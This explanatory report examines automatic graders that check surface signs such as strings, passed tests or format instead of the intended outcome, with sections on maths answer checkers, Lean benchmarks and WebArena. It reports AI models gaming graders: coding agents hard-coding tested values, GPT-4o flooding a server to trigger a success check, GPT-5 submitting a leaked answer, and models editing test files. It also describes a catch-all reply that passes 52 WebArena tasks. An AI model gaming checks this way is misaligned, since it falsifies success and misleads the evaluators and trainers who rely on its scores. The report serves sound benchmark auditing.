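# Graders that check surface tokens instead of the intended outcome

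## What does an automatic grader actually read?

An automatic grader is a program, model or procedure that turns an AI system's output into a verdict or a score. Researchers use graders to compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and developers use them to train new systems. Many graders check for a matching string, a passed test, a flag in a simulator or some other sign of the outcome their designers care about, without examining the outcome itself.

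If the stored answer to a maths question is "1/2" and a model answers "0.5", a program that compares the two strings character by character marks the answer wrong, even though the numbers are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, uses this pair as an example. A looser comparison can pass wrong answers. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, lists one string check that passes an output equal to the stored answer and another that passes any output containing it. The second check would pass "11/2", because it contains "1/2".

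A grader can also accept incorrect work even when its checks have not been loosened. Suppose the task is to write a function that squares a number, and the tests try 2, 3 and 10. A program that returns 4, 9 and 100 for those three inputs, and does nothing else, passes every test but cannot square 5. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described coding agents that wrote the tested values straight into their code during training.

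A *surface token* is the sign that a grader reads. (These are not the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models process.) The *referent* is what the sign should stand for, such as a correct number or a function that squares. In a *false reject*, the grader reports failure although the system reached the goal, as with "0.5". In a *false accept*, the grader reports success although the system did not reach the goal, as with the three memorised squares. Papers also call these errors false negatives and false positives, and call the grader a verifier, checker, evaluator or judge. The stored solution is the *reference answer*.

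Which verdicts count as errors depends on the outcome the designer intends. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer cares about valid reasoning as well as the final number, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is also a false accept. Occasionally, the surface feature a grader checks is the intended outcome. When the instruction is to answer in lower case, a program that looks for capital letters checks the goal directly.

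### From intention to verdict

Between what a designer wants and what a grader reports lie several translations:

intention → written task → coded condition → sign read → verdict

An automatic grader reads some sign that a task's success condition has been met. The designer starts with an ability or result in mind, writes a task that should require it, and codes the condition for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing models that use software tools over many steps, gives an example. A flight-booking agent may finish with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader could read either. The message is easier to read, but the agent can produce it without booking anything.

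Grading can go wrong from the start if the task doesn't require the ability it is meant to test. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, deliberately includes airline requests that can't be fulfilled, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, which a competent agent should recognise and decline. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) found that an agent that returns only empty responses also passes these tasks. That agent has no knowledge of ticketing rules, but it scored 38% on the airline set, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

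The coded condition can also fail to match the written task. An Anthropic guide describes a problem found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, and the tests check only one location, a good script saved elsewhere fails. In another example from the guide, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was working on a later version of τ-bench when it found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the model failed the task as written. Whether that was a false reject depends on whether the designers wanted the customer served or the expected procedure followed, but the coded condition accepted only the expected procedure.

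A model usually writes a paragraph, not a bare number, so the grader must extract an answer before it can compare anything. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, the grader for grade-school word problems takes the last number in the response. If a response ends with "she has 12 apples left after 3 days", the grader extracts the 3. *Tulu 3* also reports that models often ignored the requested format on competition problems, and that looking for the answer in three ways instead of one could raise reported scores by up to 10 points with no change to the models.

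The last step is the comparison, which is where "0.5" failed. Many maths graders apply a long list of hand-written equivalence rules to avoid such failures, but these lists have gaps. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that such rules have trouble matching. Even a correct comparison yields a wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues describe two requirements. *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Checking surface tokens is mostly a failure of outcome validity, though the empty replies on τ-bench show how easily the two kinds of failure overlap.

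### One grader for scoring and for training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For chat assistants, the score has often come from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces that second model with an automatic grader.

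The term comes from *Tulu 3*, which used a very simple version of the method. An output earned a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts covered grade-school maths, competition maths and instructions that a program can check. For the competition problems, the developers reused the benchmark's answer-checking logic for the training reward, so they trained and evaluated the model with the same check.

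*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. Its first model, R1-Zero, produced 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm favoured those that scored above the group's average. For maths, the grader read a final answer in a set place, such as inside a box, and for programming it ran the code against test cases. Outputs that placed their reasoning between the right tags earned a further reward of equal weight. The paper reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. AIME answers are whole numbers, which leaves little room for formatting disputes or lucky guesses, so this is good evidence that a model can gain real ability from a crude check.

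The same tasks are now routinely used for both training and benchmarking. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt plus a grader and report that the same task can serve either purpose. An employee at one supplier said requests for training tasks were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. A faulty grader produces wrong benchmark scores, and in training it also rewards whatever behaviour triggered the fault.

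### What the errors do to a score

Let s be the true success rate of a system, ρ⁺ the false-accept rate (the share of failures that the grader passes) and ρ⁻ the false-reject rate (the share of successes that it fails). The measured score m is then

m = s(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − s)ρ⁺

The first term counts successes that the grader passes, and the second counts failures that it passes. Suppose a system succeeds on 20% of tasks and both error rates are 10%. Then m = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The score is six percentage points too high, and almost a third of the passes went to failed attempts.

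A grader that makes both kinds of error at the same rate overrates weak systems, because they give it many failures to pass wrongly and few successes to reject. It underrates strong systems for the opposite reason, so with 10% errors of both kinds, a true success rate of 90% comes out as 82%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the true success rate at which the bias changes direction, which in the present notation is s = ρ⁺/(ρ⁺ + ρ⁻). In their example, with 30% false accepts and 10% false rejects, the grader overrates every system whose true success rate is below 75%. The overrating is greatest when successes are rare. If a system succeeds once in a hundred tries, a grader with 10% errors of both kinds reports about 11%, and more than nine in ten of those passes are false.

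Real graders seldom have equal false-reject and false-accept rates. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared two string checks on answers to open-ended questions, 115 of them correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Containment, which checks only whether the output contains the reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The true success rate is 82%, exact matching gives 48%, and containment gives 70%. Containment is closer to the true rate here, but 26 wrong answers are too few to establish how often it would accept a wrong one.

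A grader's errors can reverse the ranking of two systems if its error rates differ between them. Suppose a grader never accepts a failed attempt. Model A succeeds on 50% of the tasks but writes its answers in unusual formats, so the grader rejects 30% of its successes and reports 35%. Model B succeeds on 40% and uses conventional formats, so the grader rejects only 5% of its successes and reports 38%, which places it above A. If the false-accept and false-reject rates are the same for every system and add up to less than one, the errors preserve the ranking but shrink the gaps. With both rates at 10%, a true lead of ten points appears as eight.

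If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate, s = (m − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), which turns the 0.26 back into 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it for imperfect diagnostic tests. To estimate the error rates, someone has to grade a sample of outputs by hand. In one setting that Lee and colleagues worked through, about 200 hand-graded outputs were enough to estimate the true rate with an interval ten points wide. But error rates estimated on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade biology answers from two other models. The quantity 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was about 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler applied a single set of error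 rates to both models, one corrected comparison put the worse model ahead with apparent confidence. Error rates depend on the outputs being graded as well as the grader, so a model that has found a way past the check can push ρ⁺ far above the estimate from an earlier sample.

### Three routes to an undeserved pass

Some false accepts are accidents, while others result from something the system did. CAISI quotes the evaluation group METR on models that modified the tests or scoring code, obtained the answer used to check their work, or exploited other loopholes in the task. CAISI's own logs contain an example of each.

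In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, the grader checks a target server for an effect such as a crash. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent an unending stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader recorded a success even though GPT-4o had not exploited the flaw.

A model can submit the answer a grader expects without doing the work itself. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover a secret string. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of someone else's solution, searched it for text in the right format, and submitted the genuine string it found there.

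On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI caught several models editing the test files. The edits didn't affect the scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

The evaluator's intention is the standard in all of these cases, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call the use of leaked answers "solution contamination" and the exploitation of a gap in the scoring "grader gaming". An *exploit*, likewise, is any output that the grader accepts although the system did not do the intended task, whether or not any deceit was involved.

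The main subject here is models that produce the sign a grader checks for without doing the task. Evaluators can often stop leaks by cutting off access to the answers, and tampering by keeping the grader out of the model's reach. Neither measure would have helped with the crashed server or the memorised squares, where the grader ran exactly as its author had coded it. The discussion below covers leaked answers and altered graders only where they bear on how often scores are gamed.

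### Why designers use such checks anyway

Scale is the simplest reason to grade automatically. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or about 5.3 million outputs to grade. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years. A string comparison needs no person and takes negligible compute per output.

Anthropic also lists speed, objectivity, reproducibility and ease of debugging as advantages of graders written in code. Reproducibility matters a lot when two laboratories want to compare results, since a language model asked to grade the same answer twice may give two different verdicts. The weakness Anthropic lists is that code graders can reject valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. Developers still calibrate all other graders against human experts, but experts are slow and expensive.

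DeepSeek's developers declined to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, such models could be exploited during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. On this view, a fixed rule is safer and needs less computing power. That is reasonable when the rule checks a whole-number answer in a box, but the case is weaker when it checks a program against three tests.

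The low price covers only running a check, and writing a sound one costs more. Barber and Denain heard that a single training task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and their interviewees named resistance to exploits as the most important mark of quality. A founder of a company that builds such tasks told them that achieving this takes "many many iterations".

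## How reliably are mathematical answers and proofs checked?

Most mathematics exercises have one undisputed right answer, but a model can write it in many ways. An *answer checker*, a grader that compares a model's final answer with the reference answer, has to accept every correct form and reject everything else. The common checkers seldom pass a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones, and how many depends on settings that are rarely reported with published scores. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because they need no reference answer, but a program can confirm that a proof is sound without confirming that it proves the intended statement.

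### Inside an answer checker

In *Omni-R1*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical checker, which they wrote to reward a model that reasons with images. The program takes the text after a marker such as "Final Answer:" and *normalises* it, which means removing differences that should not matter, such as extra spaces, punctuation and opening words like "Answer is". It then tries several comparisons, starting with the most reliable. If both answers can be read as numbers, the program compares them as numbers. If they contain mathematical expressions, it tests whether the expressions are equivalent. It compares anything else as text. Other checkers look for a box instead of a marker, because many models put their final answer inside the box command of LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics.

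Each of these steps can go wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures from a public ranking of open models, whose checker required each response to end with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct". The checker extracted nothing from a response that ended by concluding that somebody has 5 cars, with the 5 in a box, or from one that ended with "So it's" and the fraction 1/9.

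Normalisation can do too little or too much. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x" as a pair that a rule-based checker can fail to match, although only the spaces differ. It also lists "18.8°" and "18.8". A program that drops units would match the second pair, but it would also accept "5 km" when the correct answer is "5 m".

A program must turn text into algebra before it can compare expressions symbolically. The leaderboard's old checker reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to its last character, 0, and could not read intervals, matrices or "100%". Even when it parsed both answers correctly, it did not match 1/3 with 0.333333, or "k = 1" with "1".

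Loosening the comparison to accept correct answers in other formats can also make a checker accept wrong ones. Some open-source checkers handle percentages by also trying the reference answer divided by 100 and multiplied by 100. This lets "0.5" match "50%", but it also accepts 5,000 when the reference is 50.

### Testing a checker with answers known to be right

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured a checker's errors without grading outputs by hand. She rewrote a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, then gave it to the checker as if a model had written it. If the reference is ½, the rewrite might add a full stop, use a different LaTeX command for the same fraction, or write the fraction as 2/4. Because the rewrite is still correct, any rejection is a false reject. If a rewrite does change the meaning, such as by adding one to a number, any acceptance is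 a false accept. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and researchers usually use it to test models, by rewording the question, rather than to test graders.

Her audit used 4,990 reference answers. 2,990 came from standard mathematics datasets, and she generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of those. She applied 43 kinds of rewriting, in 14 groups, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two are settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. The default reads LaTeX, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker is a string normaliser descended from the one DeepSeek used for its DeepSeekMath model. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical match within a tolerance, then a symbolic match using the algebra program SymPy.

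Xin listed the answer forms that each checker ought to handle and scored it only on those, because a checker that was never designed to unpack boxed answers isn't broken when it fails on one. Choosing the forms involves judgement, and she published the list so that others could dispute it.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites scored | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted, dataset answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
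| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 57.5% |

All of these rewrites were correct, so a perfect checker would have accepted 100% of them. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Xin says this spread arose on identical inputs, which is not quite right, because the size of the scored set varied with each checker's scope. Leaving out the generated answers narrows the range to 57.5–88.3% and swaps the top two checkers. The plain setting of Math-Verify comes last by more than 25 points with or without those answers.

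The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Scope explains part of this disagreement, because Xin computed the figure over all 31,266 rewrites, including about 8,300 in forms that the plain setting does not cover. Still, a researcher who reports only that "we graded with Math-Verify" omits the setting, which can change half the verdicts on correct answers.

Xin found that false rejects mostly had trivial causes, whereas earlier writing had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the false rejects in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain setting. The LaTeX setting accepted ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break.

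However, those shares depend on what Xin chose to test. Whitespace and punctuation made up 15,704 of the 31,266 rewrites, and sets only 634. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of the first group and 37.5% of the second, so it handled sets about as badly, but the test included fewer of them. Xin acknowledges that models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewriting equally often, and she doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score. Her audit is good evidence that these faults exist and that many would be easy to fix, but it doesn't show how often they affect a given model's answers.

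### A rejection and a crash are different failures

The cascade's two percentages in the table are the same because it accepted every rewrite on which it returned a verdict, 87.3% of the total. It returned no verdict on the rest because the program could not parse the input. These included all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and all its errors were rejections.

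If the surrounding software scores a crash as zero, the model gets the same score whether the checker crashes or wrongly rejects its answer, but the two failures need different fixes. A wrong rejection requires a better test of equality, while a crash requires a better parser or a second checker that runs when the first fails.

The distinction matters even more when testing a checker on wrong answers. A program that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them, so its false-accept rate is 0% even though it returned no verdicts. Xin therefore reports *coverage*, the share of inputs that receive a verdict, and gives no error rate where coverage is zero.

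### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

Xin also found a false accept that follows from a single line of arithmetic. Numerical comparisons need some tolerance, or 0.3333 would never match 1/3. The cascade uses a *relative* tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which means that it accepts an answer a for a reference r when

|a − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |r|

For a reference of 5,000, the permitted gap is 0.5, so 5,001 fails. For 10,000, the gap is 1, so 10,001 passes. A whole number that is off by one therefore passes only when the reference is at least 10,000. In the audit, the cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with references of at least 10,000 and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

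The false-accept rate over all 1,287 cases is 16.0%, but the checker never errs on small answers and always errs on large ones. The range of wrong answers it accepts also widens as the reference answer grows. With a reference of one million, any whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100 passes.

A tolerance of one part in ten thousand is reasonable for a measured length, but counting problems often have answers so large that it would accept a count that is off by one, which is wrong. Comparing whole numbers exactly and keeping the tolerance for decimals would fix this. The fault could not have affected the gains DeepSeek reported on AIME, a competition whose answers are no larger than 999.

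### How many real answers are lost

Xu and colleagues measured false rejects in answers written by a model. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker that is common in training software. They kept the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models then regraded these, and a response counted as a false reject only if both models judged it correct. About 87,000 responses qualified, or 38.5% of the 226,000. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and disagreed with the models on one.

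The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. It differs from the false-reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The same numbers give a rough lower bound for that rate. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If the checker correctly accepted all of the other 774,000, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The real rate must be somewhat higher, since some of those 774,000 had no box or were wrong. This estimate is consistent with a measurement cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. For ordinary mathematics, it seems reasonable to expect these checkers to reject about one correct answer in ten.

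Xu and colleagues found that, in real model outputs, checkers most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the reference used ordinary language, such as "odd" against "Any odd number of participants". Formatting was the second most common cause, and the third was notation, such as "k < −5" against the interval (−∞, −5). Xin found that whitespace was the most common cause, but she tested a mix of rewrites she had chosen herself.

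Some of their categories are debatable. They accept 1.3% where the reference answer is 1.27%, and 85.71 where it is 600/7. A teacher who had asked for an exact value would mark both wrong. One example in their list is plainly a mistake, because the reference contains ten numbers and the supposedly equivalent answer leaves out the 10. Given the hand check of 200, these problems don't threaten the main finding, but they do show that even people who study answer variants can find it hard to tell them from errors.

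They trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (small by current standards), to read the question, the reference and the model's answer and to output "True" or "False". TinyV runs only after the rule-based checker has rejected an answer, and it added 6% overhead to training. Because it can overturn rejections but not acceptances, it can only reduce false rejects and increase false accepts. Suppose it accepted 90% of the 87,000 correct answers that had been rejected and 5% of the 139,000 wrong ones. That would recover about 78,000 correct answers and let through about 7,000 wrong ones. This is a clear gain for a benchmark score, but the benefit is less clear for training, where a model may learn to produce whatever wrong answers TinyV accepts.

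False rejects are much more common when the answers are awkward to write down. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose for their hard-to-verify answers. The checkers recognised 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers, and none accepted more than 1.6% of the wrong ones. A learned reward model recognised far more of the correct answers but also accepted many more wrong ones. These problems are deliberately unrepresentative. But developers who want dependable rewards tend to drop such problems from training and testing, so the average false-reject rate on the remaining problems understates how often the checkers would reject correct answers across all problems.

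### What this does to published scores

Changing only the answer checker raised the average math score on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 4.66 percentage points. In early 2025 Hugging Face replaced the old checker with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 submitted models. On the test's 1,324 hard competition problems, the average model was credited with 61 more correct answers.

The gains were very uneven, which matters because readers mostly use a leaderboard to compare models. Scores for models from the Qwen family more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, largely because the old checker could not extract the boxed answers those models gave. If the new verdicts are right, the old checker had rejected nearly two thirds of the DeepSeek models' correct answers. The top twenty in mathematics changed almost entirely, and some models rose by 200 places or more in the overall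 ranking. Unequal false-reject rates had distorted the ranking, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

The maintainers did not at first regard this as a fault. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked why one Qwen model scored so far below related models. The maintainers replied that the model did not end its answers in the expected format, and that such answers do not count even when they are mathematically correct. They added that the prompt shows the format in worked examples and that the rule followed established practice. The low score was accurate if the test is meant to measure how well a model copies a format as well as its mathematical ability. Hardly anyone reads a mathematics score that way, and Hugging Face later came to regard the rule as a fault.

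The new checker, Math-Verify, is better, but it can also distort scores. Hugging Face announced that it had completely fixed the listed problems, but Xin's later audit found it rejecting fractions followed by a full stop. In the test by Tao and colleagues, it recognised 38.6% of the correct answers. When two papers report model scores a few points apart, the difference may therefore come from the checkers, and readers can't rule this out unless both papers name the checker, its version and its settings.

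### Proofs and the statements they prove

A different approach is to ask for a proof and have a computer check every step. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for this. Its *kernel*, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows. In a Lean benchmark, the model receives a formal statement and must supply a proof. Differences in notation and phrasing no longer affect the grade, and a fluent but invalid argument fails.

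The kernel determines, with as much certainty as mathematics offers, whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But a person, or increasingly a language model, has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel has no access to the original. In this report's terms, an accepted proof is the surface token and a solution to the problem as posed is the referent, and the two coincide only if the translation is faithful.

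Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for unfaithful translations in five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that scan each statement for known hazards. If a statement contains a division, for example, a program tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that the divisor is not zero, and reports a finding if it can't. Other programs search for values that make the statement false, or for assumptions that contradict one another. The programs reported 4,833 findings and could certify the fault in 398 of them.

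Neither number is a count of broken problems. The scan covered 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, and counted a fault again in each version that contained it. A single statement can also trigger several findings. Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, calls them "recall-oriented flags", meaning that the programs err on the side of reporting too much. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. Of the 398 certified faults, 199 are axiom declarations in ProverBench files, and a model could cite these axioms without proving them. The audit shows that faults are common in these benchmarks, but it doesn't give an error rate for any of them.

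### Statements that are too easy, and statements that are false

An earlier version of CombiBench contained a problem that became too easy when it was translated. The original is an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N, where a period is a shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. To express "shortest", the translator wrote that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by zero always leaves it unchanged, so the statement assumed something impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can prove the statement in a few lines without reasoning about repeating sequences. Mathematicians call such a statement *vacuous*, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the problem by requiring the smaller number to be greater than zero.

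The opposite fault makes a problem impossible to prove. In another CombiBench problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first formal version omitted the condition that the 997 points are distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement is false and no model could prove it.

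Lean's own conventions cause subtler trouble. Every operation in Lean must return something, so dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one (2 − 3 = 0). One FormalMath problem defines M as the set of all values of a² + 1 and N as the set of all values of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and asks for a proof that N contains all of M and more. In ordinary arithmetic, b = 1 gives 2, the smallest member of M. In Lean's natural numbers, 1 − 4 is 0, so b = 1 gives 5, and N has no member below 5. N therefore lacks the 2 in M, so the formal statement is false even though it looks identical to the original.

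A translation can also lose part of the question. One olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but a common version of miniF2F keeps only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recount how an AI prover called Aristotle resolved Erdős Problem 124 with a trivial proof. This was possible because the formal version was weaker than the one Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then. Strong provers are good at finding surprisingly short proofs, which are a useful warning that the translation may be faulty.

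Specialists can misjudge faithfulness too. The audit's main example of a missing assumption is a textbook exercise about linear maps, whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the condition essential, but the result holds in every dimension if one assumes the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does. The Lean version is therefore more general and still true.

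The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command that searches for the next step of a proof could leave a gap in the proof, and a second error could then stop Lean before the theorem reached the kernel, without the usual warning. The evaluation of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 accepted at least three apparent proofs this way because it relied on the absence of an error message, which normally accompanies the kernel's approval but doesn't guarantee it.

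### Checking the translation

False statements in a benchmark lower a prover's score, and weakened ones raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified faults by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable, but after the corrections one solved 3 and the other 2. Scores fell when the researchers switched from ProofNet to a version in which people had repaired the weakened statements. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible total is not evidence that the individual problems are stated correctly. Twenty problems and two small provers are too few to show how large either effect is on a whole benchmark.

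No kernel can check a translation, since one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. Language models can help, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems whose faults were already known, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models still disagree in borderline cases. LeanTrail, a tool that matches the results in a paper with the Lean code meant to formalise them, relies on a model to judge the translation. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) reports that, in tests on 98 items from three projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated some partial formalisations as more complete than they were, while GPT-6 Sol rated some faithful ones as partial. It recommends that a person confirm any verdict of "formalised" before relying on it.

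Authors can also disclose when a formal proof establishes less than the intended claim. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) labels each entry by whether its formal statement is the full textbook claim or a narrower one, and excludes the narrower ones from its count of delivered results. Twenty entries have the narrower label. In eleven of them, the definitions already contain the textbook's conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof even though it doesn't derive that conclusion.

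## What goes wrong when an agent's answer is matched against a string?

A maths checker compares two expressions, and the answer is right if they are equal. An agent that works on websites also often finishes with a short answer, such as a count, a name or "yes", but that answer is supposed to report something the agent found or did, and a string comparison can't confirm that the agent found or did it.

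WebArena is a good case because several groups have audited its grading. Its 812 tasks use working copies of an online shop, a shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and the software-development site GitLab, plus a map and an encyclopedia. Many earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence, which penalised agents that took a different route. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) aimed to grade the result instead.

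### WebArena's checks

WebArena grades written answers with three rules. *Exact match* requires the answer to equal the reference answer, while *must include* only requires the answer to contain it. Zhou and colleagues intended *must include* for unordered lists and for answers where a few key items matter, such as a customer's name and email address. *Fuzzy match* uses a language model, originally GPT-4, to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. For example, one task asks for the walking and driving times between two places. *Must include* would accept an answer that swapped the two times, because it would still contain both strings. A language model can notice the swap, and can also accept "2:58" for "2h58min".

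Other tasks require the agent to reach a page or change something, so a program inspects the page's address, its contents or the website's database. If the task is to add a museum route to a file on GitLab, the program reads that file. Some tasks combine several checks, and *Secure-CUA* (2026) notes that an agent must satisfy all of them to pass.

The loosest string rule, must-include, is also much more common than the strictest, exact match. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) counted 176 must-include tasks and 45 exact-match tasks.

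Checks of page state are closer to the intended outcome, but they only test the conditions that someone wrote down. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, found a faulty check in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that adds images. The task is to subscribe to a forum, but the program checks only that three other forums are absent from the sidebar, so an agent that does nothing passes.

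### One reply for dozens of tasks

An agent can pass 52 WebArena tasks without opening a page by sending the same reply to every task. The reply lists every whole number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false", "none", "unknown" and a few similar words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found it with BenchJack, their automated exploit finder, which succeeded against all ten benchmarks they tried.

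When the reference is a single word, the must-include check splits the answer into words and looks for the reference among them, so "12" does not match "2". The long reply still passes because it contains "2" and every other small number as separate words. It passes any must-include task whose only required string is one of its entries, such as a question about how many orders a shop received or whether a product is in stock.

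The 52 tasks are 6.4% of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues measured this after a first round of repairs, which had limited answers to 4 kilobytes. The reply just fits, at about 3,900 characters. The best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena paper scored 14.41%, so a reply that involves no browsing scores more than two fifths as much, on a slightly stricter grader. A strong agent would gain less from this reply because it already answers many of these questions correctly.

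Wang and colleagues show that the exploit works, but they don't show that models use it. Ordinary answers can still benefit from the same rule. An agent that is unsure between two customers and names both will pass if either is right, and so will one that writes "it was not Smith" when the answer is Smith. Zhu and colleagues estimated that faults in WebArena's string matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. In their checklist for benchmark designers, they ask that substring checks handle negation and withstand an agent that lists every possible answer, and the must include rule does neither.

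### Good answers that fail

String rules also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of the 23 from WebArena, 5 (21.7%) were acceptable. In one, the agent had to find single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a books forum. It correctly listed all five recommendations, but WebArena marked the run as a failure.

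Two language models judged each run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the 150 runs, including every run on which the models disagreed, and a majority vote settled the remaining disputes. People and models often disagreed on these harder cases. Across the four sets of judgments, between 7.7% and 20.2% of failures were attributed to grader errors or broken tasks.

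The audit shows that WebArena rejects some good answers, but 23 runs is too small a sample to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for 5 out of 23 is about 10% to 42%. The audit also covered only failures, so it didn't measure false accepts.

A larger review from October 2026 gives a better estimate. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in four configurations on a 165-task subset of WebArena, and had people review every failed run. The reviewers found 9 to 14 missed successes per configuration, and counting them raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Across all four configurations, 47 of 468 failures (10%) were actually successes, near the bottom of the range from the smaller audit.

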